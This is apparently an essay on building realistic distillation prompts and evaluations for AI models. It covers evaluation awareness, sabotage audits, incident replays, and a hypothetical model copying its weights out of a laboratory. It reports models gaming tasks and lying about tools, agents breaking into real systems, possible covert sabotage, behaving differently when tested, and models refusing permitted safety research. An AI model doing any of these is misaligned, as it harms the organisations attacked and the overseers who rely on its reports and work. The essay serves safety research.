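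However, the simulation was no better on average than a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The simpler forecast scored better in 9 of the 20 categories. The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

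Calculator hacking is also some evidence for the method. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release, even though nobody had thought to test for it.

### Whether the model notices

The researchers checked whether replays look like tests to GPT-5.2 by comparing its behaviour in real conversations, replays and conventional tests on three measures of evaluation awareness.

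| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three measures, the rate in replays was within 2.6 times the rate in real conversations. A separate copy of the model classified 5.1 per cent of replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

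The 5.4 per cent for real conversations shows that even real use sometimes looks like a test. Many of these mistakes involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. A distillation prompt therefore doesn't have to convince the teacher completely. In the notation of the blackmail example, the credence $q$ should match its value in the same situation in deployment, which may be below 1.

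This experiment was a favourable case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of conversations that other models had begun, then judge whether each conversation came from a test. The original model's identity still affected the verdict, no matter how many messages the new model replaced. A new model can therefore detect traces of the original model in a replay. Distillation often avoids this problem because the teacher is usually the deployed model and the conversations are its own.

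### The same replays as distillation prompts

Williams and colleagues replay conversation openings to forecast and audit, but the same openings could serve as distillation prompts. Sequence distillation may not require a replay, because the log already contains the teacher's reply to a real user. Replaying an opening provides more samples of the teacher's reply and the probabilities that logit distillation needs. For on-policy distillation, the student could generate its own continuations of the same openings.

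For ordinary conversation, such prompts come close to meeting all four conditions. They are safe because the reply only goes into a file, the teacher suspects a test about as often as it does in real use, and the tasks are ones users already give it. Many bad habits are also common enough to appear in replays. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 replies, so a million replays would contain around 2,000 examples. A developer could measure that habit precisely and remove the examples before training the student. Convincing prompts are therefore possible for a large class of misconduct, including some that does serious harm, such as encouraging a user's delusions.

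Few people outside the developer can make prompts from its users' conversations. OpenAI notes that these conversations are private, so labs usually cannot share them with independent researchers. Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Those forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

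### How little a clean run proves about rare events

Replays are much less informative about rare behaviour. Let $p$ be the probability that a replay contains some misbehaviour. If $n$ replays are independent, the probability that none of them contains it is $(1-p)^n$. A developer who sees no misbehaviour can find the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, by setting this probability to 0.05:

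$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A million clean replays therefore limit the rate to about three in a million, but provide little evidence about anything rarer. Behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in them, yet it would occur about ten times in a service that handled a hundred million conversations.

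The bound also assumes that the graders never miss a case and that the replays resemble future use. OpenAI's practical limit is higher than the bound, as it does not expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, that gave a threshold of 2.9 in 100,000, nearly seven times the $3/n$ bound.

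For a developer interested in dispositions, the overall rate can be misleading. It is the product of two quantities:

$$p = s \times m$$

$s$ is the share of conversations in which the critical situation arises, and $m$ is how often the teacher misbehaves when it does. Suppose the situation arises once in 100,000 conversations, so that a million replays contain ten examples, and the teacher behaves well in all ten. By the same reasoning, $m$ could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26 per cent. If the situation never arises in the replays, $m$ could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, no matter how small the bound on $p$ is.

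Ten prompts in a million would also have little effect on the student. A developer can give them more weight by searching the logs for critical situations and using them more often. Williams and colleagues propose something similar for forecasting, where the estimate would have to be corrected for the uneven sample. Distillation needs no such correction, because the developer can choose the mixture of prompts. But a developer can't sample situations that the logs don't contain, and Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not bring out risks that come with a new model's abilities or tools.

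### When the replay has to answer back

Replaying an agent's session is harder than replaying a chat because the agent may run a command and wait for the result. If the original model never ran that command, the log contains no result to return. Rebuilding every system the session touched may be impossible, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

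Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools while GPT-5.5 continued about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only versions of network services. A detector based on GPT-5.4 then tried to identify the real continuation in each pair of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, which is close to guessing.

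That is much better than the result for the invented audits, although the two experiments used different comparisons. The researchers had also tuned the simulator against this detector over eight rounds, strengthening the detector as they went, so a different or more capable model might be better at spotting the simulation. The result is also an average over ordinary work, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. A teacher that seized an unexpected opportunity would be taking such a path. Read-only access could not show what would have happened if the teacher had changed something, so the simulation would probably be least reliable when the teacher acted on the opportunity, which is the behavior of most interest.

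OpenAI now uses the method for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is useful for misbehaviour common enough to count, but by the $3/n$ rule, misbehaviour that never appeared in the 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in every 18,000.

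Another way round the problem is to generate only one turn. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 252,557 real agent sessions for places where a model had misbehaved. They cut each session just before the bad decision and asked other models for the next turn, without carrying out any commands in it. This produced 4,125 test cases. On average, nine recent models responded acceptably in 26.7 per cent of the cases, and in only 8.1 per cent of those where the right response was to check something before going on.

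Such cases could make good distillation prompts because they focus on decisions that models get wrong, and the commands in the answers can't do any damage if nobody runs them. With pass rates this low, however, a developer would have to discard most of the teacher's answers or find a better teacher. Much of the misconduct is also mundane, such as repeating a failed command unchanged or claiming that tests passed when nobody ran them.

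A single turn may also be too short to reveal serious misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model whose steps could each look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. If a replay stops after the first step, the student may copy a harmless-looking action without the developer learning what the teacher would have gone on to do.

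LURE appends a test request to a real agent session. This lets the developer choose the critical situation instead of waiting for one to appear in the logs, while keeping the long history before it real. But the appended request is still staged, and the teacher may notice if it doesn't fit the rest of the session or offers a power that no user would hand over. The method is also better suited to testing what a teacher does when asked than what it does on its own initiative. Researchers at Anthropic have combined real and invented material differently, by giving a collection of real system prompts and tool definitions to the model that improvises an audit.

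### Incidents as prompts

Ordinary logs contain few critical situations, but by 2026 developers also had records of serious incidents. A developer could end such a record just before the original model's first wrong step and have a better-behaved teacher model respond from there. The student would then learn from a real situation.

OpenAI did something close to this with its long-running internal model. After the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed, the company suspended access and used the incidents to write new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging for incident-based prompts, although the company gives no figures and made other changes at the same time. To check its new safeguards, OpenAI also replayed some of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. It cautions that a replay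 may not reproduce the misconduct, because output is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect.

The incidents that became public in July 2026 were more serious. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

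OpenAI's agents therefore seem to have known they were in an evaluation. What Anthropic's models believed is less clear, but a model told to attack practice targets could easily mistake a real organisation for one of them.

In these cases, a test led to real break-ins, so they were both tests and real incidents. If a teacher recognised a replay of the Hugging Face incident as an evaluation, its suspicion would not necessarily distort its answer, because the original was also an evaluation. It matters more whether the teacher believes the target system belongs to someone outside the evaluation. A prompt that reproduced this uncertainty could teach a student to stop and check whether a target is within its permitted scope, which would be useful since the same mistake could happen again. The prompt would reveal much less about a model in ordinary use that knows a target is real and wants to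 break in anyway.

A model may also mistake a real record for a test. Anthropic has found that Claude models often mistake harmful situations for evaluations, even when the transcript comes from real use. A log of a break-in shares many features with a security exercise, especially if the break-in began as one.

Publicity makes this worse over time. The training data of a teacher trained before July 2026 cannot include reports of the incidents, but later models' data may, and those models may recognise a replay. Their answers might then reflect how people judged the original behaviour more than what the models would do in a new case. The developer could change names, dates and technical details, but each change would replace part of the real record with something invented.

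There are also very few incidents. The 700 agents at Hugging Face are not 700 independent examples, because they shared an environment and worked together. Even if we generously count that break-in and Anthropic's three as four independent cases, a teacher that behaved well in replays of all four could still misbehave in up to 53 per cent of similar situations, at 95 per cent confidence ($1 - 0.05^{1/4}$). The sample is also skewed towards misconduct that somebody noticed, because a developer cannot replay misconduct it never detected.

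Finally, the real opportunity no longer exists when an incident is replayed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it tightened isolation, network controls and monitoring. A replay has no real victim, and a teacher that realises this no longer faces the original choice. The teacher may have no way to tell if the replay lasts only one turn, but if the developer lets it continue, a simulator has to invent the responses of another company's systems, perhaps without any record of how they would have behaved.

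## The UK AI Security Institute's tests for research sabotage

A developer with no record of a critical situation can simulate one. In the best documented attempt, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated a research job inside an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that a model that did so could introduce subtle bugs into oversight tools or poison the training data of later models. The models had difficulty telling the simulated workplace from a real one, but they could still recognise the sabotage scenarios because of what the job involved.

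### A simulated research job

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each scenario asked the model to monitor, change or improve the behaviour of an AI model. The researchers varied four features:

- **Purpose.** Some research had an ordinary aim, such as better mathematics. Other research had an aim that the model might object to, such as reducing self-preservation or making models less quick to report suspected wrongdoing.
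- **Activity.** The model might write synthetic training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitor for user traffic.
- **Replacement threat.** The AI model under study was either the tested model itself or a different one.
- **Autonomy.** The tested model either worked alone or helped a user.

Sabotage meant doing the job badly in a way that changed the studied model less, or left it closer to the tested model's own values. For instance, a model asked to write training examples that discourage self-preservation could write weak ones.

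The scenarios are safe because the company, its staff and its computers do not exist. The researchers used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the result of every command the tested model runs. The auditor, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout, could also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, for example after a refusal.

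On its own, the auditor often invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. Souly and colleagues therefore built a scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages what it sees. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends to Anthropic's servers, and used these requests to imitate Claude Code's tools and the way it handles long sessions. They told the tested model, in effect, that it was an internal version of Claude Code at Anthropic.

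### No confirmed sabotage, and many refusals

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A language model grader flagged a small share of the transcripts, but the researchers read a subset of those flagged and judged every one they read a false alarm. In most, the tested model had given a reasonable justification for doing less than the best possible work.

This is encouraging, but the grader was hard to tune without confirmed cases of sabotage. Reading the flagged transcripts also cannot reveal sabotage the grader missed, and competent sabotage might look like slightly poor work.

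Anthropic has tested a different auditing process on models that it knew to be saboteurs. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so the result is mainly evidence that audits can catch open sabotage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes that auditors failed to identify the altered model in another recent exercise, and questions how far success with altered models carries over to real ones.

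Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. Such a model could produce the same clean record as an honest one. A clean record is therefore much better evidence that a teacher does not sabotage readily than that it is not waiting for a good opportunity.

Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to do the research, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. The purpose of the research mattered most. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often objected to reducing other models' self-preservation or their freedom to report wrongdoing. They sometimes also objected to taking part in their own training, or to changing production models without more human oversight. Yet removing the replacement threat did not change the overall refusal rate.

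When the preview of Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it refused somewhat less. In some transcripts it considered refusing, decided it was overthinking the implications, and did the task. When working alone, both models often skipped the task and called the tool that signals completion. A few automatic reminders sometimes led them to reconsider and comply.

The models also refused to help outside the tests. While preparing the study, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to format some text describing the scenarios, and it refused to help with research involving deception. Another asked Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would report being in deployment when they were in a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed only after reading a written justification, and the Opus 4.5 preview refused even then. Two anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but they show that the tendency seen in the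 staged scenarios also exists in real use.

Refusals also make a finding of no sabotage less informative. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 jobs and does the other 40 honestly. By the rule for clean samples used above for replays, its sabotage rate on the jobs it accepts could be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/40}$, or about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it had done all 100 jobs honestly, the limit would have been about 3 per cent.

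### Suspicion from the environment and from the task

Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evaluation awareness. Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the simulation, such as a fake-looking tool result or a user who behaves oddly. Task-driven awareness comes from the task itself. Companies probably do not yet give models many of the high-stakes tasks that safety researchers want to test, so a well-informed model could suspect a test even in a flawless simulation.

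To test the simulated environment on its own, the researchers started with real Claude Code sessions by the Institute's staff. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the auditor simulated a new session around the same task. The researchers then showed models the real and simulated sessions side by side and asked which came from an evaluation. The Opus 4.5 preview did best, answering correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The other Claude models did worse than chance. The researchers did not include GPT-5 in this test.

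The scaffold had therefore removed most of the obvious flaws, at least for these models. The comparison was imperfect because Sonnet 4.5 had written all the real sessions, while for each judge the simulated sessions it saw were its own. This could have influenced the scores, since Li and colleagues found that a transcript's author affects how real it looks. A score well below 50 per cent would also mean that a model had noticed a difference but misinterpreted it.

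The sabotage scenarios were harder to disguise. The new scaffold helped, since Sonnet 4.5 judged its version less test-like than the original Petri version in 74 per cent of pairs. But the Claude models could still reliably distinguish the scenarios from the staff's real sessions, often citing the high stakes and sensitive subject. The real sessions were mundane work, so a model could tell them apart by subject alone. The result does not show that the models could tell a staged opportunity to sabotage safety research from a real one, because the researchers had no real examples to compare.

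Some models also said without being asked that they might be in a test. Across the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 per cent of cases without reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7 and 17.1 per cent, although it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at identifying the scenarios as tests when asked. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. These figures include passing and hypothetical remarks, and the models often went on to treat the job as real.

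Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the difference between the two sources clearer. Let $q$ again be the teacher's credence that its situation is real. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{test})} \times \frac{P(\text{task} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{task} \mid \text{test})} \times \frac{P(\text{details} \mid \text{task, real})}{P(\text{details} \mid \text{task, test})}$$

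The first ratio compares how common real sessions and tests are overall. The second depends on the task, and the third depends on the environment. A perfect simulation of the environment makes the third ratio 1 but does not change the second.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 real sessions for every test, and that a task appears in one real session in 100,000 but in one test in 10. In a perfect simulation, the odds that the situation is real are 1,000 × 0.00001/0.1, or 0.1, which gives a $q$ of about 9 per cent. If the simulation contains a flaw that is ten times as common in tests as in real sessions, $q$ falls to about 1 per cent.

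As with the replays, a low $q$ need not make the scenario a bad guide if the teacher would be equally doubtful about the same task in deployment. Souly and colleagues make this argument for the case where tests and deployment contain the same mix of tasks. Flaws in the test environment are more of a problem because they lower $q$ only in the test. A real job may also last for weeks and give the teacher many more chances to check its surroundings than a short simulation does, which would raise $q$ above any level reached in the simulation.

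The second ratio can also change even if the staging does not improve. In the invented example, if companies began to assign the task in one real session in 1,000, $q$ in a perfect simulation would rise to about 91 per cent. Suspicion caused by the task itself may therefore decrease for ordinary safety research as companies assign more of it to models, but this is less likely for opportunities that no company would knowingly give a model.

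### Filters, rewritten scenarios and real files

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) includes two changes meant to reduce the environmental clues. A second model, the realism classifier, checks each of the auditor's moves before it reaches the tested model and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. The researchers also revised the scenario instructions to add specific names and places, remove wording that implied a lack of oversight, and make opportunities for misconduct subtler and later in the conversation.

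They tried both changes on ten models. For the Claude models, the median fall in stated evaluation awareness was 37.2 per cent with the classifier, 21.7 per cent with the new instructions and 47.3 per cent with both. These are relative reductions, so slightly more than half of the stated awareness typically remained even with both changes. Anthropic had worked to reduce stated awareness, and had no firm evidence of how much unstated awareness fell with it.

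Making the scenarios subtler led several models to take drastic action on their own initiative less often, and the transcripts suggested that some had missed or ignored the opportunity among the surrounding details. A lower rate of misconduct in a more realistic scenario may therefore mean that the model did not notice the opportunity. As a distillation prompt, such a scenario would show the student little more than how the teacher does routine work.

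The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge finds a staged transcript more realistic than a real one, and it doesn't depend on what a model says unprompted. The test case in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) was a programming job with a test that no correct program could pass. The user told the model not to alter the tests, which gave it a reason to cheat.

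The average win rate was 4.6 per cent when Petri generated everything, and 32.8 per cent when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the more realistic setting revealed no hidden misconduct in this case. However, a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a job is real.

Real files made much less difference in a scenario where a model learns that it will soon be shut down and can prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero with the files added. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the files to the rewrite raised it only to 19.3 per cent. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the task had become the main obstacle.

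Chats have a similar problem. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, researchers gave the auditor a tool that wrote more convincing user messages. The win rate for the first message alone rose from 23 to 47 per cent, but whole audits looked no more real. The judge repeatedly flagged the harmful subject and an unnaturally neat storyline. It also flagged harmful subjects in real chats, but rarely neat storylines. Better staging might therefore fix the storyline, but the harmful subject would raise suspicion even in real use.

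### More computation and real coding tools

In their September 2026 work, Ahlqvist and colleagues try to make the test environment more realistic in two ways. The first is the repeated drafting and criticism described above, which uses more computation on each of the auditor's moves. The second is Dish, which runs the tested model inside a real coding assistant instead of an imitation. According to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the assistant supplies its own system prompt and tools, and the auditor interacts with it as a human user would. The researchers intercept the traffic between the assistant and the model so that they can still control what the model sees.

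Win rates rose for every model in the main tests of both methods, but most stayed far below 50 per cent. The drafting method covered up to 149 varied scenarios, while the tests of Dish covered 12 coding scenarios, each worded in two ways.

| Model tested | Win rate in varied scenarios: standard Petri → repeated drafting | Win rate in coding scenarios: standard Petri → Dish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
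| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Only the gains from Dish for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining Dish with repeated criticism gave every model its highest win rate in the coding scenarios, though GPT-5.5's was only 9 per cent. Dish alone did little to reduce stated suspicion. For Claude Opus 4.7, adding criticism to Dish cut the average awareness score from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

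The extra computation helped mainly when the auditor used it to revise one draft many times. With Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of revision raised the win rate from 9 to 34 per cent, while generating more drafts without revising them barely helped. The drift away from the intended subject also grew, with the score for following the scenario falling from 0.89 to 0.79.

The researchers also tried spending a similar amount on much longer audits with several branches. The most alarming branch usually contained more misconduct than the revised audit but looked less real. A developer searching for any sign of trouble might prefer the longer audits. The revised audits are more useful for distillation prompts because the aim is to record what the teacher would do outside a test.

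Ahlqvist and colleagues then repeated the Institute's method of holding the task fixed, starting audits with the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and comparing the result with the original session. Neither method alone reached a 20 per cent win rate with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and combining them did not reliably help. Models could still tell from the environment that these were simulations, even on ordinary tasks. These results were much worse than the Institute's, possibly because the newer models are better judges, although the two studies also used different simulations and prompts.

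Starting further into a real session seems to help more. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had an auditor continue real coding sessions. When compared with other real sessions, the continued sessions won 42 per cent of the time, the original sessions 43 per cent, and audits built from scratch 29 per cent. But they tested everyday problems, such as a locked file, rather than sabotage of safety research.

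Models can behave differently when an audit is more realistic. In one standard audit, the instructions stated outright that Sonnet 4.6 worked for an illegal drug market, and it refused every request for drugs. In the revised version, the instructions read like those of an ordinary online shop and the user wrote like a customer. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and returned a ranked list before stopping itself a turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused both versions. Across the scenarios, the number of Sonnet 4.6 transcripts that scored high for complying with such requests rose from 4 to 19.

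Reduced suspicion may not explain that change, since the revised requests were also less blunt. Greater realism also doesn't always expose worse behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite research on Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to almost nothing with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave.

### The scenarios as distillation prompts

As distillation prompts, the Institute's scenarios meet the first and third conditions set out at the start. They are safe to run as long as the developer doesn't train real models on any data the teacher writes, and current models can do the jobs. They are most useful for conduct that the teacher shows openly, such as careful research, reasoned objections and requests for human approval. A developer could also build scenarios around ordinary research tasks from its own logs, whose subjects would arouse less suspicion.

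A student trained on unfiltered answers from the Opus 4.5 preview would also learn to refuse much safety research, which the developer may not want in a successor. If the developer discards the refusals, the student gets no examples from the tasks that the teacher always refused. A teacher that refuses less often, such as Opus 4.1, would supply those examples, but they would show a different model's behavior.

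Petri tends to return to an earlier point in a conversation after a refusal or a remark about testing, which creates a similar problem. The last branch is often the one in which the auditor saw no suspicion, but the model may have been suspicious without saying so. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to be small with current models. It could become larger if a developer collected thousands of final branches as training data and filtered them again for remarks about tests. The resulting prompts could favour teachers that do not voice their suspicions.

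The fourth condition, that the disposition shows in what the student copies, is the hardest to assess. A teacher that refrains from sabotage because it suspects a test gives the student none to copy. If the teacher sabotages the work subtly and the grader misses it, the student may learn to produce the same slightly poor work. The prompt would then pass on the disposition without revealing it to the developer.

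A later set of tests from the Institute suggests a partial solution to this problem. According to Lim and Neo, the Institute cuts off invented transcripts of sabotage partway through and asks models to continue them. A developer could give a teacher these unfinished transcripts and collect examples of it stopping, undoing the damage and telling someone, without waiting for it to begin sabotage on its own. These examples would show the student how to recover from sabotage, but the developer still would not know whether the teacher would have started it.

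## A model with real authority inside an AI laboratory

The UK AI Security Institute had to invent the company in which it tested models for research sabotage. At a real company, a model might help build its own successor, using real training data, spending a real computing budget and sending messages to colleagues who act on them. It might then find that it could copy its weights to a computer outside the company before anyone could stop it. The developer wants the successor to report such an opportunity without taking it, so the ideal distillation prompt would record what the current model does when it finds one.

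The case is hypothetical, but laboratories already give models a good deal of their research. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In March 2026 the company's AI agents worked more hours in total than its human staff for the first time, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The agents still depend heavily on people and spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input.

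METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI but found that human researchers remain in control. Outsiders cannot easily check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid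 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of progress. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company meets it when capabilities advance, or look set to advance, at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

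Later that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. The delay does not apply to safety, alignment or security work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work. The exemption would also let a new model immediately start work on safety research, where the Institute feared sabotage.

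### The safe-to-dangerous shift

A developer who runs a prompt must limit the harm the model can do in response, but a useful deployment gives the model some power over the world and therefore some power to do harm. Safety researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift.

In symbols, let $h(x)$ be the worst harm that the model could do in situation $x$, and let $c$ be the most harm that the developer will risk to collect training data. The set of distillation prompts $D$ then contains only situations in which

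$$h(x) \le c$$

In the critical situations, $h(x)$ is greater than $c$. None of them can be in $D$, however much effort the developer puts into realism.

This is true almost by definition, but the argument also needs the premise that the difference in danger eventually changes the text the model receives. A language model's input is text, not $h(x)$, so if a safe situation and a dangerous one produce exactly the same text, the model has the same probability of each response in both. Chat prompts, such as requests for dangerous advice, are often identical in safe and dangerous situations.

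That premise is more plausible for agents. When an agent acts, its surroundings respond, and in a safe environment the developer has to invent those responses from the first harmful action onwards. The more power the agent has and the longer it works, the more the developer has to invent. Differences between invented and real responses have little room to show in a single decision about whether to approve a colleague's request, but a great deal in a month of research with access to the company's computers.

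Developers cannot easily find out how much the model notices. Comparing its conduct in scenarios that look like tests with its conduct in scenarios that look like deployment may not reveal this, because both kinds have to be safe and so both are tests. A model that recognised them all as tests would behave the same way in both and might still behave differently in deployment. Probes of a model's activations have the same weakness, because developers need data from real deployment to confirm that a probe detects the right thing.

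Danger is also a matter of degree. Laboratories accept some risk each time they put a model to work, and the logs of that work record what the model did with its authority. Laboratories can draw prompts from these logs, but only up to roughly the level of risk they have accepted. A laboratory whose models already run experiments under supervision lacks prompts for situations in which a model could do serious damage before a supervisor reacted.

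### Generalization without room for mistakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI system could really succeed at rogue behaviour, such as sabotage or escape. In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he argues that developers must ensure good behaviour on dangerous inputs by training and testing on safe ones, and that they cannot fix a failure and try again. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in controlling an AI's motives.

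Ordinary distillation relies heavily on the developer being able to discard a bad answer and try again, since the discarded answer harms nobody. In the imagined laboratory, if the teacher copies its weights to an outside computer, discarding the transcript does not undo the escape.

A staged version might represent the teacher accurately, but the developer could confirm this only by comparing it with the real event, which would mean taking the risk that staging was supposed to avoid.

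Several of the difficulties Carlsmith adds are acute in research. Even on safe inputs, a developer may be unable to tell whether the teacher behaved well, since a weak experiment may be an honest mistake. Tasks that take many months or need very expensive equipment can supply a few examples, but not the large number that training requires. Safe inputs also become scarcer as models improve, because a system that is good enough at hacking is dangerous to run behind ordinary security, even on tests that were safe for its predecessor.

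Carlsmith also gives reasons why the problem may be manageable. A developer needs the model to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will meet, not on every conceivable one. The developer gets only one try at each new set of dangerous inputs, but success on earlier sets is evidence that the method works, and the developer can use the model's labour to prepare for the next set.

### The cost of inventing a laboratory

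To avoid both problems, a prompt builder could try to invent a workplace with no noticeable differences from a real one, but this would take a lot of information. *Entanglement*, an essay on the limits of AI evaluation, starts from the conjecture that anyone who wants an AI to solve an important task must give it a lot of information about its environment. A test of the same task needs just as much information, and the tester has to make up whatever is not real.

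The essay defines the minimum entanglement of a task as the least information the AI needs to do it. Chess needs very little, since a program that receives only the position of the pieces can play as well as a robot that sees the room and its opponent. The minimum also depends on how good the result has to be. Someone can round a project's individual expenses if they need the total cost only to the nearest thousand dollars, but not if they need it exactly.

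Some ways of telling the AI less only move the information elsewhere. A user could tell the AI nothing about the game in progress and ask it for a program that plays chess, but the program would then need to be given the position. The user could also ask for the best move in every possible position, which avoids describing the current one but replaces a small task with an enormous one.

Tasks also differ in how much they depend on complete, real details. A traveller can get useful holiday tips by naming a country and a liking for hiking, so a tester can invent such a request in a minute. A tax return with invented invoices is wrong. Research on a new model includes both kinds of task. Experiments can be suggested from incomplete details, but working out why a training run failed requires code, data and records of the run that all fit the same fault.

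Consistency becomes expensive quickly. Among $n$ facts there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs that could contradict each other, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 facts and 499,500 for 1,000. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, so the real burden is smaller, but it can still grow faster than the number of facts. Distillation adds to the cost because it takes many prompts. The developer has to invent many workplaces, or keep one workplace consistent from many starting points.

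The cost argument is a conjecture, and nobody has measured how the information needed grows with a task's importance. *Entanglement* mentions mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another, as a possible definition, and money or working hours as a rougher substitute. The cost may also fall as AI systems take over the writing. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, point out that better models will help create realistic tests but will also be better at telling tests from reality. They do not know which ability will grow faster.

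### Deployment awareness

Even if a developer overcomes most of these obstacles and the teacher has low evaluation awareness, rarely recognising a staged scenario as a test, its deployment awareness may still be high enough to matter.

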